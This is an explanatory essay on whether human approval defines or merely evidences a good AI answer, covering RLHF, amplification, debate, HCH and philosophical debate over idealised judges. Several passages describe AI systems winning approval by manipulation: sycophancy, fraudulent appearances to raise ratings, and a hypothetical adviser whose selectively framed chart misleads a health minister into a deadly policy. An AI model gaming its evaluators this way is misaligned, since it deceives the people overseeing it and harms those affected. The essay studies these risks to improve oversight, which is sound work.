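# Human endorsement as the definition of a good answer or as evidence of one

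## Two ways to use human approval as a standard for AI answers

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, *endorsement* is a person's judgement that an answer is good, correct or worth acting on. Developers train models on endorsement and then use it to check whether the training worked. Researchers disagree about how endorsement relates to an answer's quality. Some define a good answer as one that a person would endorse under ideal conditions, such as after very long reflection or with many copies of themselves to consult. Others hold that an answer is good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and that endorsement is fallible evidence of its quality. The difference matters most when an AI system knows more than the person judging it, because it may then be able to win endorsement for a bad answer.

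### Why AI systems learn from human judgements

A developer can train a program to play Go without asking anyone's opinion, because the rules determine who has won. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call this kind of automatic scoring an algorithmic training signal and point out that most useful tasks lack one. No program can score whether a car is driving "well", so people supply the signal by demonstrating the task or rating attempts at it. Some tasks are too large for one person to do or properly assess, and their example is designing a transit system.

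Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that human values are too complex to capture in simple rules, so human judges are still needed. People often judge particular cases well without being able to state the principle behind their judgement. Developers therefore ask people a large number of questions about which of two actions or outcomes is better, train a model to predict the replies, and optimise the AI system to produce what the model predicts people will prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of this kind. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), find human judgement at every stage of the modern training process, from curating data to auditing finished systems and overseeing them in use.

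The system receives the judge's verdict, not a direct measure of the answer's quality. It can earn a better verdict by giving a better answer, or by changing what the judge believes or notices without improving the answer, and training rewards both equally. Christiano and colleagues describe an agent that learns to maximise the satisfaction users report. Reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit to society fairly well until an agent optimises it hard. The agent may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

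None of this requires an intention to deceive. Irving and Askell note that a system that learned only from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists misleading information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the behaviours that unreliable feedback can reward. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, on open-ended research tasks that people struggle to check, human approval "does not indicate correctness" and direct training on feedback is not enough.

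Here, *manipulation* means changing a judge's verdict in a way that does not depend on the answer being good. This definition already relies on some standard of goodness, and people dispute whether manipulation can be defined without one. Judges also make mistakes when no one manipulates them, because of biases. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues study such biases in people who evaluate AI output.

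### Methods for helping the judge

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of judging AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones where human judgement is reliable.

*Amplification* makes a judge more capable by letting them split a question into parts and hand the parts to copies of themselves or to AI assistants. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a human expert picks useful subquestions, the current model answers them, and the expert combines the results into an answer to the original question. Their experiments used toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human.

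*Distillation* trains one fast model to reproduce the answers of that slower joint process. The new model then assists the expert in the next round, so together they can attempt slightly harder questions each time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this cycle by its usual name, iterated distillation and amplification.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge then decides between them. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether the claim is true as an empirical question.

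These methods help the judge and may improve the verdict. But to say that the verdict has improved, one needs a view of what it is supposed to get right.

### The definitional and the evidential reading

Let *a* be an answer and *J\** an *ideal judge*, meaning the person or group that results from taking a real judge and changing their situation in thought: more time, more information, copies to consult, protection from interference. These changes are the *idealisation*, and what *J\** would say about *a* is the *ideal verdict*. On the **definitional reading**,

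Good(*a*) if and only if *J\** would endorse *a*,

and the right-hand side is what makes the left-hand side true.

Irving and Askell come close to stating this. They list what stops people from giving correct answers, including biases, missing expertise and limited capacity to think. They then imagine someone who has all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time, and help in spotting their own biases. They suggest that alignment could be defined as "the answer they give then", an idea that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They doubt that this equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of processes, and they expect some disagreements to remain even then. They work with human judgement anyway, partly for a practical reason. Philosophers dispute whether actions are good in an objective and universal sense, but even if they are, nobody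 can yet train an AI system on that sense of good.

On the **evidential reading**, an answer has its quality independently, and endorsement by a judge *J* makes it more likely that the quality is there:

P(*a* is good | *J* endorses *a*) > P(*a* is good).

AISI takes this view when it states the problem, assuming that a model's outputs have a "ground truth quality" that is knowable in theory even if nobody can see it immediately. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes the same view of moral and political questions, treating human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as its final standard. It argues that a discriminatory policy's popularity would not establish that it is just.

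The inequality also shows how manipulation weakens approval as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an adviser's recommendations are good, and that a judge endorses 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An endorsed recommendation is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If the adviser learns to get 90% of its bad recommendations endorsed as well, that probability falls to 50%, the same as for any recommendation before the judge sees it. The judge now endorses more recommendations, but an endorsement is no longer evidence that a recommendation is good.

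Some proposals are hard to classify as one use or the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers aligning AI with the preferences people would have if they were informed and instrumentally rational, by putting a "corrective lens or filter" over the preferences that researchers observe. This seems to make idealised preferences the definition of a good answer, but the paper adds that it may still be necessary to restrict what the AI system does. Such a restriction makes most sense if even the idealised preferences can be wrong.

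### Approved because good, or good because approved

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains a very old version of this disagreement. Socrates asks Euthyphro to define piety because he wants a standard for judging actions. Euthyphro says that the pious is what the gods love. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel, so the same act could be both pious and impious. They revise the definition to cover only what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro's definition requires the second answer, but he gives the first. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has named "an attribute only, and not the essence" of piety.

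The amendment improves the panel of judges, much as idealising them would, but it doesn't settle whether their approval makes an answer good or is evidence that it is good.

The philosopher Crispin Wright turned the exchange into a general test, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out. Both parties can accept the same equation:

*x* is *F* if and only if *S* judges that *x* is *F*, under certain conditions.

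The two uses differ over whether human approval makes an answer good or is only evidence that it is good. Shape and colour illustrate the difference. A square surface is square however it looks to anyone, so even a judgement of its shape made in the best conditions could be false. On the traditional view of colour, a thing is red because it looks red to an attentive observer with normal eyesight in good light, so a judgement of its colour made in those conditions must be correct.

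If *F* is "good answer" and *S* is the ideal judge, holders of both readings may accept the equation, and they could agree about every answer anyone ever checks. Someone who thinks quality is like shape would take the equation as a substantial claim that the ideal judge is extremely reliable, which needs support and might be false. If quality is like colour, the equation is true by definition, so the ideal judge cannot be mistaken.

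### The mixed view

The definitional reading, taken alone, gives a developer very little to work with, because nobody can run the ideal judge. The **mixed view** joins the two readings at different levels. The ideal verdict defines quality, and the verdicts of real judges are evidence of the ideal one:

P(*J\** would endorse *a* | *J* endorses *a*) > P(*J\** would endorse *a*).

The arithmetic about the adviser carries over unchanged, with "the ideal judge would endorse it" in place of "it is good".

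Most amplification proposals are best read as taking the mixed view. Christiano and colleagues write that they have no external measure of a good answer, and that the notion is only implicit in how a human decides to combine the answers to subquestions. But they also worry about manipulated ratings, which presupposes a standard that ratings can fail to match. On the mixed view, that standard is the verdict of a much better equipped judge. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a candidate for this judge, an imagined process called HCH in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves who have the same help. Christiano calls it an "inaccessible ideal" and lists approximations that someone could build.

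Irving describes amplification and debate in similar terms, as shortcuts for evaluating a computation too large to carry out in full. Safety then depends on whether the full computation is safe, including under small disturbances, and on whether training produces something close enough to it. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, however closely training approximates it. This fits the mixed view, except that asking whether the full computation is *safe* judges the ideal by some other standard, which a strict definitional reading does not allow.

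### A medical policy

Suppose an AI advises a health minister to have hospitals send heart patients home two days earlier. It first describes patients stuck waiting for a bed, then shows a chart from a pilot scheme in which deaths in hospital fell. The minister approves. The chart is accurate, but it leaves out the patients who died at home. A better-informed judge, with time to study the pilot and a statistician to consult, would count those deaths too and reject the policy. Suppose also that the policy will cause 300 additional deaths a year, whoever approves it.

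If the verdict of today's minister defined quality, the policy would have become good the moment the pitch succeeded. The definition uses an idealised judge to avoid that result. We assume for now that the ideal judge would agree with the better-informed one.

| | Why the recommendation is bad | What went wrong when the minister approved |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional reading | The ideal judge would refuse it | People treated the minister's verdict as the standard, which it is not |
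| Evidential reading | The extra deaths outweigh the free beds, whatever any judge would say | The approval was a misleading sign of quality |
| Mixed view | The ideal judge would refuse it | The approval was a misleading sign of the ideal verdict |

In all three rows, the 300 deaths do not depend on a verdict. Someone who holds the definitional reading can say the deaths are exactly what would lead the ideal judge to refuse, but the step from "300 more deaths and a shorter wait for a bed" to "a bad policy" still depends on the judge.

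The case becomes harder if the minister has a month, a full archive and a team of assistants, but the adviser writes the summaries in the archive and the assistants are copies of the adviser. The minister studies the policy at length and approves it with more confidence than before. On the evidential reading, the minister is simply a better-resourced judge who is still wrong. Someone who holds the definitional reading or the mixed view must either accept that the policy is good, because the judge they described endorses it, or reply that this was never the ideal judge, because a proper idealisation would have kept out the adviser's material. Most people would want to give the second reply, but whoever writes the standard must then say which influences to keep out, and justify the list by something other than the fact that those influences lead to the wrong verdict. It is therefore unclear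 whether defining a good answer by the ideal verdict makes manipulation impossible or moves the problem into how the ideal judge is specified.

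## Deciding whether approval defines or indicates a good answer

Anyone setting a standard for AI answers has to decide, before describing an ideal judge, whether the judge's approval defines a good answer or only indicates one. The choice can differ from question to question, because approval relates to quality differently when an AI system checks a proof than when it suggests how a city should spend its money.

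### A procedure

1. Ask whether anything besides a verdict settles the question. Suppose two people disagree about an answer. If a calculation, a measurement or a later event could show that one of them is wrong, then endorsement is evidence of what the check would find. The check may cost too much to run, or lie fifty years off. What matters is whether there is a fact for it to find.
2. Ask whether the ideal judge could be wrong. Describe the judge in full, without words such as "correctly" or "unmanipulated", and try to imagine this judge endorsing a bad answer. If the case makes sense, the verdict is evidence. If it is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, the verdict is the definition.
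3. Ask what the idealisation is for. Take each change to the real judge and give the reason for it. "People with more time make fewer mistakes" assumes that there is something to be mistaken about. "More time lets people find out what they want" may not.

Sometimes the replies conflict. A developer who holds that only a judge's verdict can settle some question, but gives the judge more time in order to reduce mistakes, hasn't yet decided whether approval defines a good answer or indicates one.

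### A machine-checked proof

Mathematics gives the clearest case for the evidential reading. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method is fundamentally faster: for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) time. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms, found by their AI models, that refute this. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

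2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Whatever positive ε one picks, this exponent is smaller than ε*n* once *n* is large enough, so ETH is false.

Expert opinion had mostly favored the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), although Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it in public. If expert opinion defined mathematical truth, ETH would have been true for about 25 years and then become false one week in October.

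The refutation didn't depend on the experts' approval either. OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, who are leading an outside review of the work, asked readers not to treat their participation as certification.

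In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from basic axioms. An eloquent introduction does not affect the result. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the word of the company that produced the proof, as The Next Web pointed out about an earlier result in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The method works even for proofs that no person could read, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with the company's Claude model in November 2026, which runs to about 17 million lines of Lean.

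The kernel's acceptance is a very good indicator that a proof follows the rules of logic, but it doesn't make the proof valid. Lean has had bugs, and programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. That precaution would be pointless if a proof were valid because a kernel accepted it.

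People still have to judge what the proof proves. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026), a related result that its author developed with language models and formalised in Lean, says that the computer checks the formal theorem, but a human must check whether the formal definitions match the intended ones. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than its paper does. The weaker bound still refutes ETH. An evaluator can therefore rely on the Lean check to decide whether ETH is false, but also needs the written proof to judge the exact running time.

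Whether the new algorithm is useful is a separate question, and calculation can answer much of that too. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the type it studies gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. But no calculation can settle whether this was a good way for the field to learn the answer. Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that he would have much preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking.

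### Forecasts and summaries

Suppose an AI system gives a 90% chance that a river will rise above five metres by Friday. The test of the forecast is how high the river rises. On Monday, an ideal judge with every gauge reading and unlimited time could endorse the forecast, and the river could still stay low, so the endorsement is evidence of a good answer rather than the definition of one.

We can learn little from one flood about whether 90% was a good number, but we can learn a lot from a long record. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% about events that happen nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. One who says 90% about events that happen half the time averages 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25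 anyone would get by always saying 50%. Clients may well prefer the second forecaster's manner, but their preference doesn't affect the score.

A forecast can also be reasonable given the information available when it was made and still turn out to be inaccurate. Arguably, a reasonable forecast is by definition the one an ideal reasoner with that information would give. The ideal reasoner's judgment would then determine whether a forecast is reasonable, but would only be evidence of whether it is accurate.

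A summary's usefulness similarly depends on both accuracy and relevance. Suppose a councillor has twenty minutes to prepare for a vote on a 200-page planning report. The summary states the costs correctly if they match those in the report, and the councillor's approval is weak evidence of this because they haven't read the report. Whether the summary includes what matters for the vote depends on what the councillor cares about. A natural ideal judge is the same councillor after reading all 200 pages. They could misremember a cost, but could hardly be wrong that the loss of a footpath matters to them. The reason for the extra reading doesn't assume a correct vote, since its purpose is to let the councillor compare the summary with the report.

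### Grounding and tracking

Suppose a city can afford either to keep its ice rink or to open a hospice, and everyone agrees on the costs, the number of skaters and the number of patients. An AI system recommends the hospice. No further measurement will show whether the recommendation is good. Some philosophers think there is still a fact about which option is better, independent of what anyone would think. Others think the answer depends on people's attitudes.

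Philosophers call the definitional reading of value idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would value it after some process of idealisation. The words "and because" are essential, since the "if and only if" could hold even if value were an objective feature of the world. An ideal judge who knew every fact would then know which things are valuable and endorse exactly those, but the judge would be reporting their value rather than creating it.

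Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) draws the same distinction for well-being. In his account, a subjectivist claims that the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for a person. A thermometer merely tracks the temperature, whereas a monarch's signature grounds a bill's status as law in a country where signing a bill makes it law.

As with shape and colour, agreement about the verdicts can't show whether approval defines a good answer or indicates one, even if every ideal judge chose the hospice. The second step of the procedure therefore won't settle the dispute for questions of value, but it does require developers to state which view they hold.

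### What search does to a judge's approval

A developer might try to avoid this by letting actual people's approval define a good answer. A small calculation shows why almost nobody does.

Suppose an AI system produces *N* candidate answers independently, and a judge picks the one that seems best. One candidate in 1,000, on average, is bad but more persuasive than any good answer. All the others are good. The judge picks a bad answer whenever the *N* candidates include at least one of the persuasive bad ones, which has probability

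1 − 0.999^*N*.

| Candidates | Chance that the top-rated answer is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The judge is equally competent in every row. In a test on answers drawn at random, this judge's approval would be right 99.9% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply to answers that a system has selected for their appeal to the judge. Training on human ratings also favours whatever the judge rates highest, although it isn't literally a search through a list.

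Improving the judge helps less than one might hope. To keep the chance of a bad pick at 1% with 10,000 candidates, only about one in a million answers could be both bad and persuasive. Adding a second judge could achieve that if an answer had to persuade both and the second judge's weaknesses were independent of the first's. A copy of the first judge wouldn't help, because the same answers would fool both.

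On the evidential reading, the table shows how approval loses its value as evidence. If a real judge's verdict *defines* quality, every entry in the right-hand column should be zero, since the top-rated answer is good by definition. Selection would then count as perfectly successful even with 10,000 candidates, where the judge almost always picks the answer we called bad at the outset. Defenders of the definitional reading avoid this result by appealing to an idealised judge who, they say, would have enough time and information to see through the persuasive answer and reject it.

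### Enoch's challenge

The philosopher David Enoch asks what entitles them to make that move. Sobel sets out the argument of Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) before replying to it. We trust a watch more when its battery is charged because the charge helps it track the time. If the watch's reading instead *made* it that time, a flat battery would no longer be a defect, because "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", as Enoch puts it. Likewise, an ideal judge of the time is someone whose judgements track the actual time. If there is nothing for a judge of value to track, it is unclear why anyone should improve the judge.

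Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised verdicts give the right result in every case, but he doesn't think this is enough. Many theories could fit the same cases, so a theory needs some other reason in its favour. Adding conditions until the results look right is an ad hoc repair. He thinks someone who ties value to attitudes would naturally start with people's *actual* attitudes, because the appeal of such views is that they connect what is good for people with who they are.

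Enoch also considers a defence based on ordinary practice. People who are unsure whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more vividly, and they trust their desires more afterwards. He replies that people would do this if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that vivid imagination helps them detect independent facts about value.

Enoch concedes that his arguments do not defeat a revisionary position. Someone could accept that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts, but reject that assumption and offer ideal verdicts as a replacement for the ordinary concept. Many AI developers are in roughly this situation. When Irving and Askell suggest that alignment *could be defined* as what a much better-equipped person would answer, they propose a working standard that needn't match what people already mean by "good". But a developer who takes this route still has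 to explain why people should adopt the replacement.

### Replies to Enoch

Sobel answers that the idealisation gives the judge accurate information about what each option would be like, not about its value. He compares it to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person clean their palate between samples, make sure they are about equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. The tester could do all this without knowing or caring which flavour the person will prefer. These precautions have a clear purpose even though only the person's response makes a flavour their favourite.

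The same reasoning applies to bigger choices. Sobel imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible. In one sense she wants this marriage, but in another she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the real one. Sobel concludes that subjectivists have their own reason to prefer informed desires, which is that these desires respond to what their objects are really like.

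He also rejects the claim that actual desires are the natural starting point. Butter pecan ice cream might suit a person who has no desire for it. Visitors to a town ask locals about restaurants, and they don't regard the desires they would form after hearing the answer as alien.

The adviser's chart left out deaths at home under the policy that the health minister approved. Using Sobel's argument, we can say that the minister approved an imagined policy and never endorsed the real one. This justifies telling the ideal judge about the missing deaths, without assuming that the policy is bad. A standard that defines a good answer by approval needs reasons of this kind for the influences it excludes.

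The argument doesn't justify everything that proposals for ideal judges include, and choosing the conditions of deliberation is a separate problem. The argument supports giving the minister accurate information about a policy, but a thousand copies of the minister or a century of deliberation would need their own defence, perhaps as ways of taking in that information. It also doesn't obviously exclude an adviser who describes the policy accurately and then tries to change what the minister cares about.

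Sobel defends subjectivism only about well-being, while Enoch's challenge also covers morality and reasons for action. Sobel grants that subjectivism is far more contentious outside matters of taste. He also recalls an objection he once raised himself against full information: it may be impossible to give one person an accurate sense of every possible life. Someone who has already experienced many first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. If no judge could have an accurate sense of every life, the best reason for idealising supports an ideal that can't exist.

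Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, keeps to actual desires but counts only intrinsic ones, which are desires for things for their own sake. On this view, disappointment on getting what one wanted is a sign that one never desired it intrinsically. Enoch replies that Hubin, too, must justify counting some actual desires and not others. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be within a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

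A further reply compares value with colour. Even if a thing is red because it looks red to people, how it looks under a sodium street lamp does not count. It is therefore coherent to say that a quality depends on people's responses, but only on their responses in suitable conditions. The comparison gives less help in choosing the conditions for value, because people agree far less about those than about what counts as normal light.

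Enoch maintained his objection against Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply seems to defeat the claim that *no* idealisation fits the definitional reading, at least where a person's own good is at issue. It still leaves the narrower demand that each part of an idealisation be justified without appeal to the verdict it produces. Someone writing a standard for AI answers can apply that test to each line.

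### The best case for each reading

Treating approval as evidence of a good answer, rather than its definition, explains why a top-rated answer can be bad, how a field could rely for decades on a false hypothesis, and why a second judge with different weaknesses would be useful. It also gives developers a reason to look for other evidence, such as a calculation or the record of past forecasts.

*Justice After Identity* argues that preferences are evidence on moral and political questions and not the final standard, because they can contradict each other, reflect misinformation, change with the wording of a question or adapt to oppressive conditions. Idealisation could plausibly correct the first three defects. Adaptation is harder to correct, because a person who has learned to accept a subordinate position might go on endorsing it even with complete information. If that endorsement would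 still be wrong, something other than the person's ideal verdict makes it wrong.

Anyone who holds the evidential reading must explain what endorsement is evidence of and how people could learn about it. The inequality P(good | endorsed) > P(good) is easy to test on proofs, because Lean can check which endorsed proofs are correct. For the rink and the hospice, no one has a set of answers already known to be right. *Justice After Identity* uses reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their considered judgements until the two fit together. The evidence about justice therefore consists largely of further judgements.

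The definitional reading is most attractive here. It doesn't require anyone to know facts about value beyond people's attitudes. It also guards against a kind of arrogance, because a developer who trains a system on "what is really good for people", whatever those people would think of it, will in practice train it on the developer's own opinion. If a person understood an option perfectly and still didn't want it, it is hard to see what would make that option good *for them*. Sobel's "try it, you might like it" is consistent with this, since the person who tries the option makes the final judgment.

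Most real requests contain both kinds of question. The hospital policy, for example, involves counting deaths and weighing them against shorter waits. A developer can ask for the two parts separately and judge each by its own standard.

When it is unclear whether endorsement defines a good answer or is only evidence of one, treating it as evidence is usually safer. A developer who wrongly lets endorsement define the right answer to a factual question will count successful deception as correct and have no reason to look further. A developer who wrongly treats a question of value as factual will look for checks that don't exist, but will keep asking whether the judge was misled. This second mistake can also give the developer grounds to override people who understood the choice and meant what they said.

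## Writing down the ideal process

Anyone who defines a good answer by an ideal judge's verdict has to describe that judge precisely enough to determine the verdict. "What the minister would think on reflection" is too vague, because the minister could reach different verdicts after reflecting for an hour or a century, alone or with advisers. A usable description includes whose judgement counts, how long they think, what they can see, whom they consult and when the process stops.

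### Christiano's recursive definition

The best-known attempt is HCH, which Paul Christiano first described in January 2016. In *Humans Consulting HCH* he imagines a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Let R(*Q*; *J*) be the answer Hugh writes to question *Q* when he can put questions of his own to a machine *J*. HCH is a machine for which

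*J*(*Q*) = R(*Q*; *J*) for every question *Q*.

The equation comes from Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, which gives more practical detail. The person receives the question as a computer file of at most one gigabyte and has a few days to work on it. They may write programs, run experiments, talk to friends and call *J* as often as they like, then write their answer in a second file.

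Christiano thought HCH was the best precise specification available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems. In another version of the text, he called it "pretty problematic" but said it had few competitors. One attraction is that the equation contains no words like "correct" or "unbiased". Once someone has chosen Hugh and his working conditions, the verdict depends only on what Hugh would do with each question.

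The choice of Hugh matters a lot. Christiano notes that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies the child could consult. He suspects that adults are different because they know to ask questions such as "How should I approach this?" and have time to use the replies. But he accepts that a wiser person might view the adult's process as we view the child's.

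Readers of the HCH post also asked how the process ends. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody ever does any work. One commenter replied that Hugh could answer whatever he can and split only the questions that are too complicated. Another suggested that each subquestion should be "smaller" than the one it came from, in some well-defined sense. Without a rule of this kind, more than one machine can satisfy the equation. The simplest rule is a limit on depth:

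*J*₀(*Q*) = Hugh's answer with nobody to consult,

*J*ₙ₊₁(*Q*) = R(*Q*; *J*ₙ).

This determines the answer for a given Hugh and a given *n*. But someone has to choose *n*, and the verdict may depend on that choice.

Ought, an organisation that tried to build such systems with real workers, worked out further details in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker has 15 minutes and a budget of calls to other workers, part of which they pass on with each subquestion. Workers can pass along a pointer to a long document without reading it, and open only the parts they need. Pausing a worker's clock while they wait for a reply gives them extra time to think, so Ought preferred to give the task to a new worker after each reply. The new worker has the previous worker's notes, but not anything the previous worker remembered and didn't write down.

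| | Considered judgment | HCH | Ought's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement | One named person's | Hugh's | Interchangeable workers' |
| Time to think | A few days | Not stated | 15 minutes each |
| What they see | The question file and whatever they find out | The question | The question, earlier subquestions with replies, and pointers |
| Whom they consult | *J*, friends | Copies of Hugh | Other workers |
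| When it stops | Each person stops after a few days, but the chain of calls has no limit | Not stated | When the call budget runs out |

### One question down the tree and back up

Suppose Hugh has to decide whether hospitals should send heart patients home two days earlier. With two levels of copies below him, the questions might look like this:

- Should hospitals send heart patients home two days earlier?
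  - How many more or fewer patients would die each year?
    - How did deaths in hospital change in the pilot scheme?
    - How did deaths at home change in the pilot scheme?
    - How many patients would the policy cover?
  - How much shorter would the wait for a bed be?

The copies at the bottom look things up. In this example, which uses invented figures, one copy finds that deaths in hospital fell by 20 among the pilot's 10,000 patients. Another finds that deaths at home rose by 50, and a third finds that the policy would cover 100,000 patients a year. The copy above them combines these replies to get (50 − 20) × 10 = 300 more deaths a year. A different copy reports that the wait would fall by three days. Hugh reads these two answers, decides that the shorter wait isn't worth 300 lives a year, and rejects the policy.

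Suppose that no copy asks about deaths at home. Each copy still does its own work as accurately as before, but the answer that reaches Hugh is 200 *fewer* deaths, and he approves the policy. If HCH defines a good answer, then the policy is good. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to ask more questions, including one about what he may have overlooked. This works if the copy who receives that question thinks of the patients who went home.

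### The size of a larger tree

A commenter asked Christiano to imagine a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions of the level below. The number of people is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 ≈ 1.1 billion.

At a day each, that makes 1.1 billion person-days, or about 3 million person-years. Nine-tenths of the people are on the bottom level and have nobody to consult. The answer takes about ten days to arrive if everyone asks their ten questions at once and the copies work in parallel, but about 3 million years if everyone asks one question at a time and waits for the reply.

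Christiano guessed that such a tree was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could use pointers. He said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

This is a serious difficulty, because no single person ever gains more than a day's understanding from all those years of work. That is enough for some problems. A person can find out whether White can win from a chess position by asking about each position one move later, and nobody needs to understand the whole game. General relativity may be different, since a physicist who works on it for years uses each idea to make sense of the others. The *factored cognition* hypothesis is that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces that others handle in isolation, and HCH's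 abilities depend on whether it is true.

### Versions that someone could build

Nobody can make a billion perfect copies of Hugh, so Christiano defined three variants that use algorithms or markets in their place.

- **HCHᴾ** uses a prediction algorithm *P*. Its output is *P*'s prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- **max-HCHᴬ** uses a reinforcement learning algorithm *A*, which learns to maximise a score. Its output is whatever *A* produces when it tries to get the highest rating from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
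- **HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ** is a market's prediction of what a person will say after consulting that same market. Traders could bet on the person's answer and settle up in the cases where the person gives one.

In HCHᴾ, *P* predicts one real person who has read *P*'s own answers to some subquestions. Developers can observe that person and train *P* on the result. This is easy to confuse with *P*'s prediction of HCH, which is a larger task because *P* would have to estimate the output of the whole ideal tree. Nobody can run that tree, so nobody can give *P* a correct example, though a very good predictor might still predict it well.

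The two can give opposite verdicts. Suppose *P*'s report wrongly states that deaths at home didn't change in the pilot. A person who relies on the report will approve the policy, and *P* will correctly predict this approval. The full tree of Hughs, with accurate records, would reject the policy. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general and preferred it only because someone could build it.

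He drew a similar contrast between max-HCHᴬ and a system that looks for the answer HCH itself would rate highest, and thought the second system much more likely to choose good actions. But nobody knows what ratings HCH would give, so developers can't use them as feedback in ordinary training.

### The amplify-and-distil loop

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues turned these ideas into a training procedure. It involves a human expert *H*, the model *X* that developers want to train, and a second model *H′* that learns to imitate the expert so that the developers need less of the expert's time. Four processes run side by side:

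1. *H* takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to *X*, and writes an answer. The developers record every step.
2. *H′* trains on these records until it chooses subquestions and combines replies much as *H* does.
3. *H′* and *X* together answer a large number of further questions.
4. *X* trains to produce those joint answers directly, without splitting the question.

At first *X* answers at random, so it can learn only what the expert can answer alone. Once *X* can answer simple questions, the expert can use its answers to answer slightly harder questions, and *X* learns those next.

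In one of the five test tasks, *X* received a table that maps each of 64 items to another item, and had to work out where an item ends up after a given number of steps. To find where it is after 20 steps, one can ask where it is after ten, then where it is ten steps later. A model that is reliable at ten steps can therefore help to make its own training examples for 20.

The loop solved all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than training on the correct answers. It consulted the expert between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, but it used about twice as much computation per question. The expert was a hand-coded algorithm, so the experiments did not test whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, a limitation Christiano and colleagues state plainly.

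They thought people probably could, because the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of *X* working together do only 10% better than one, their joint answers are still worth learning from. They also pointed to human organisations, which often outperform individuals.

### What became of the approach

By early 2018, Christiano already thought the approach needed more fundamental ingredients. One difficulty was learning from very large datasets, where the intermediate results may be too large for a model to memorise and too complex to recompute when needed.

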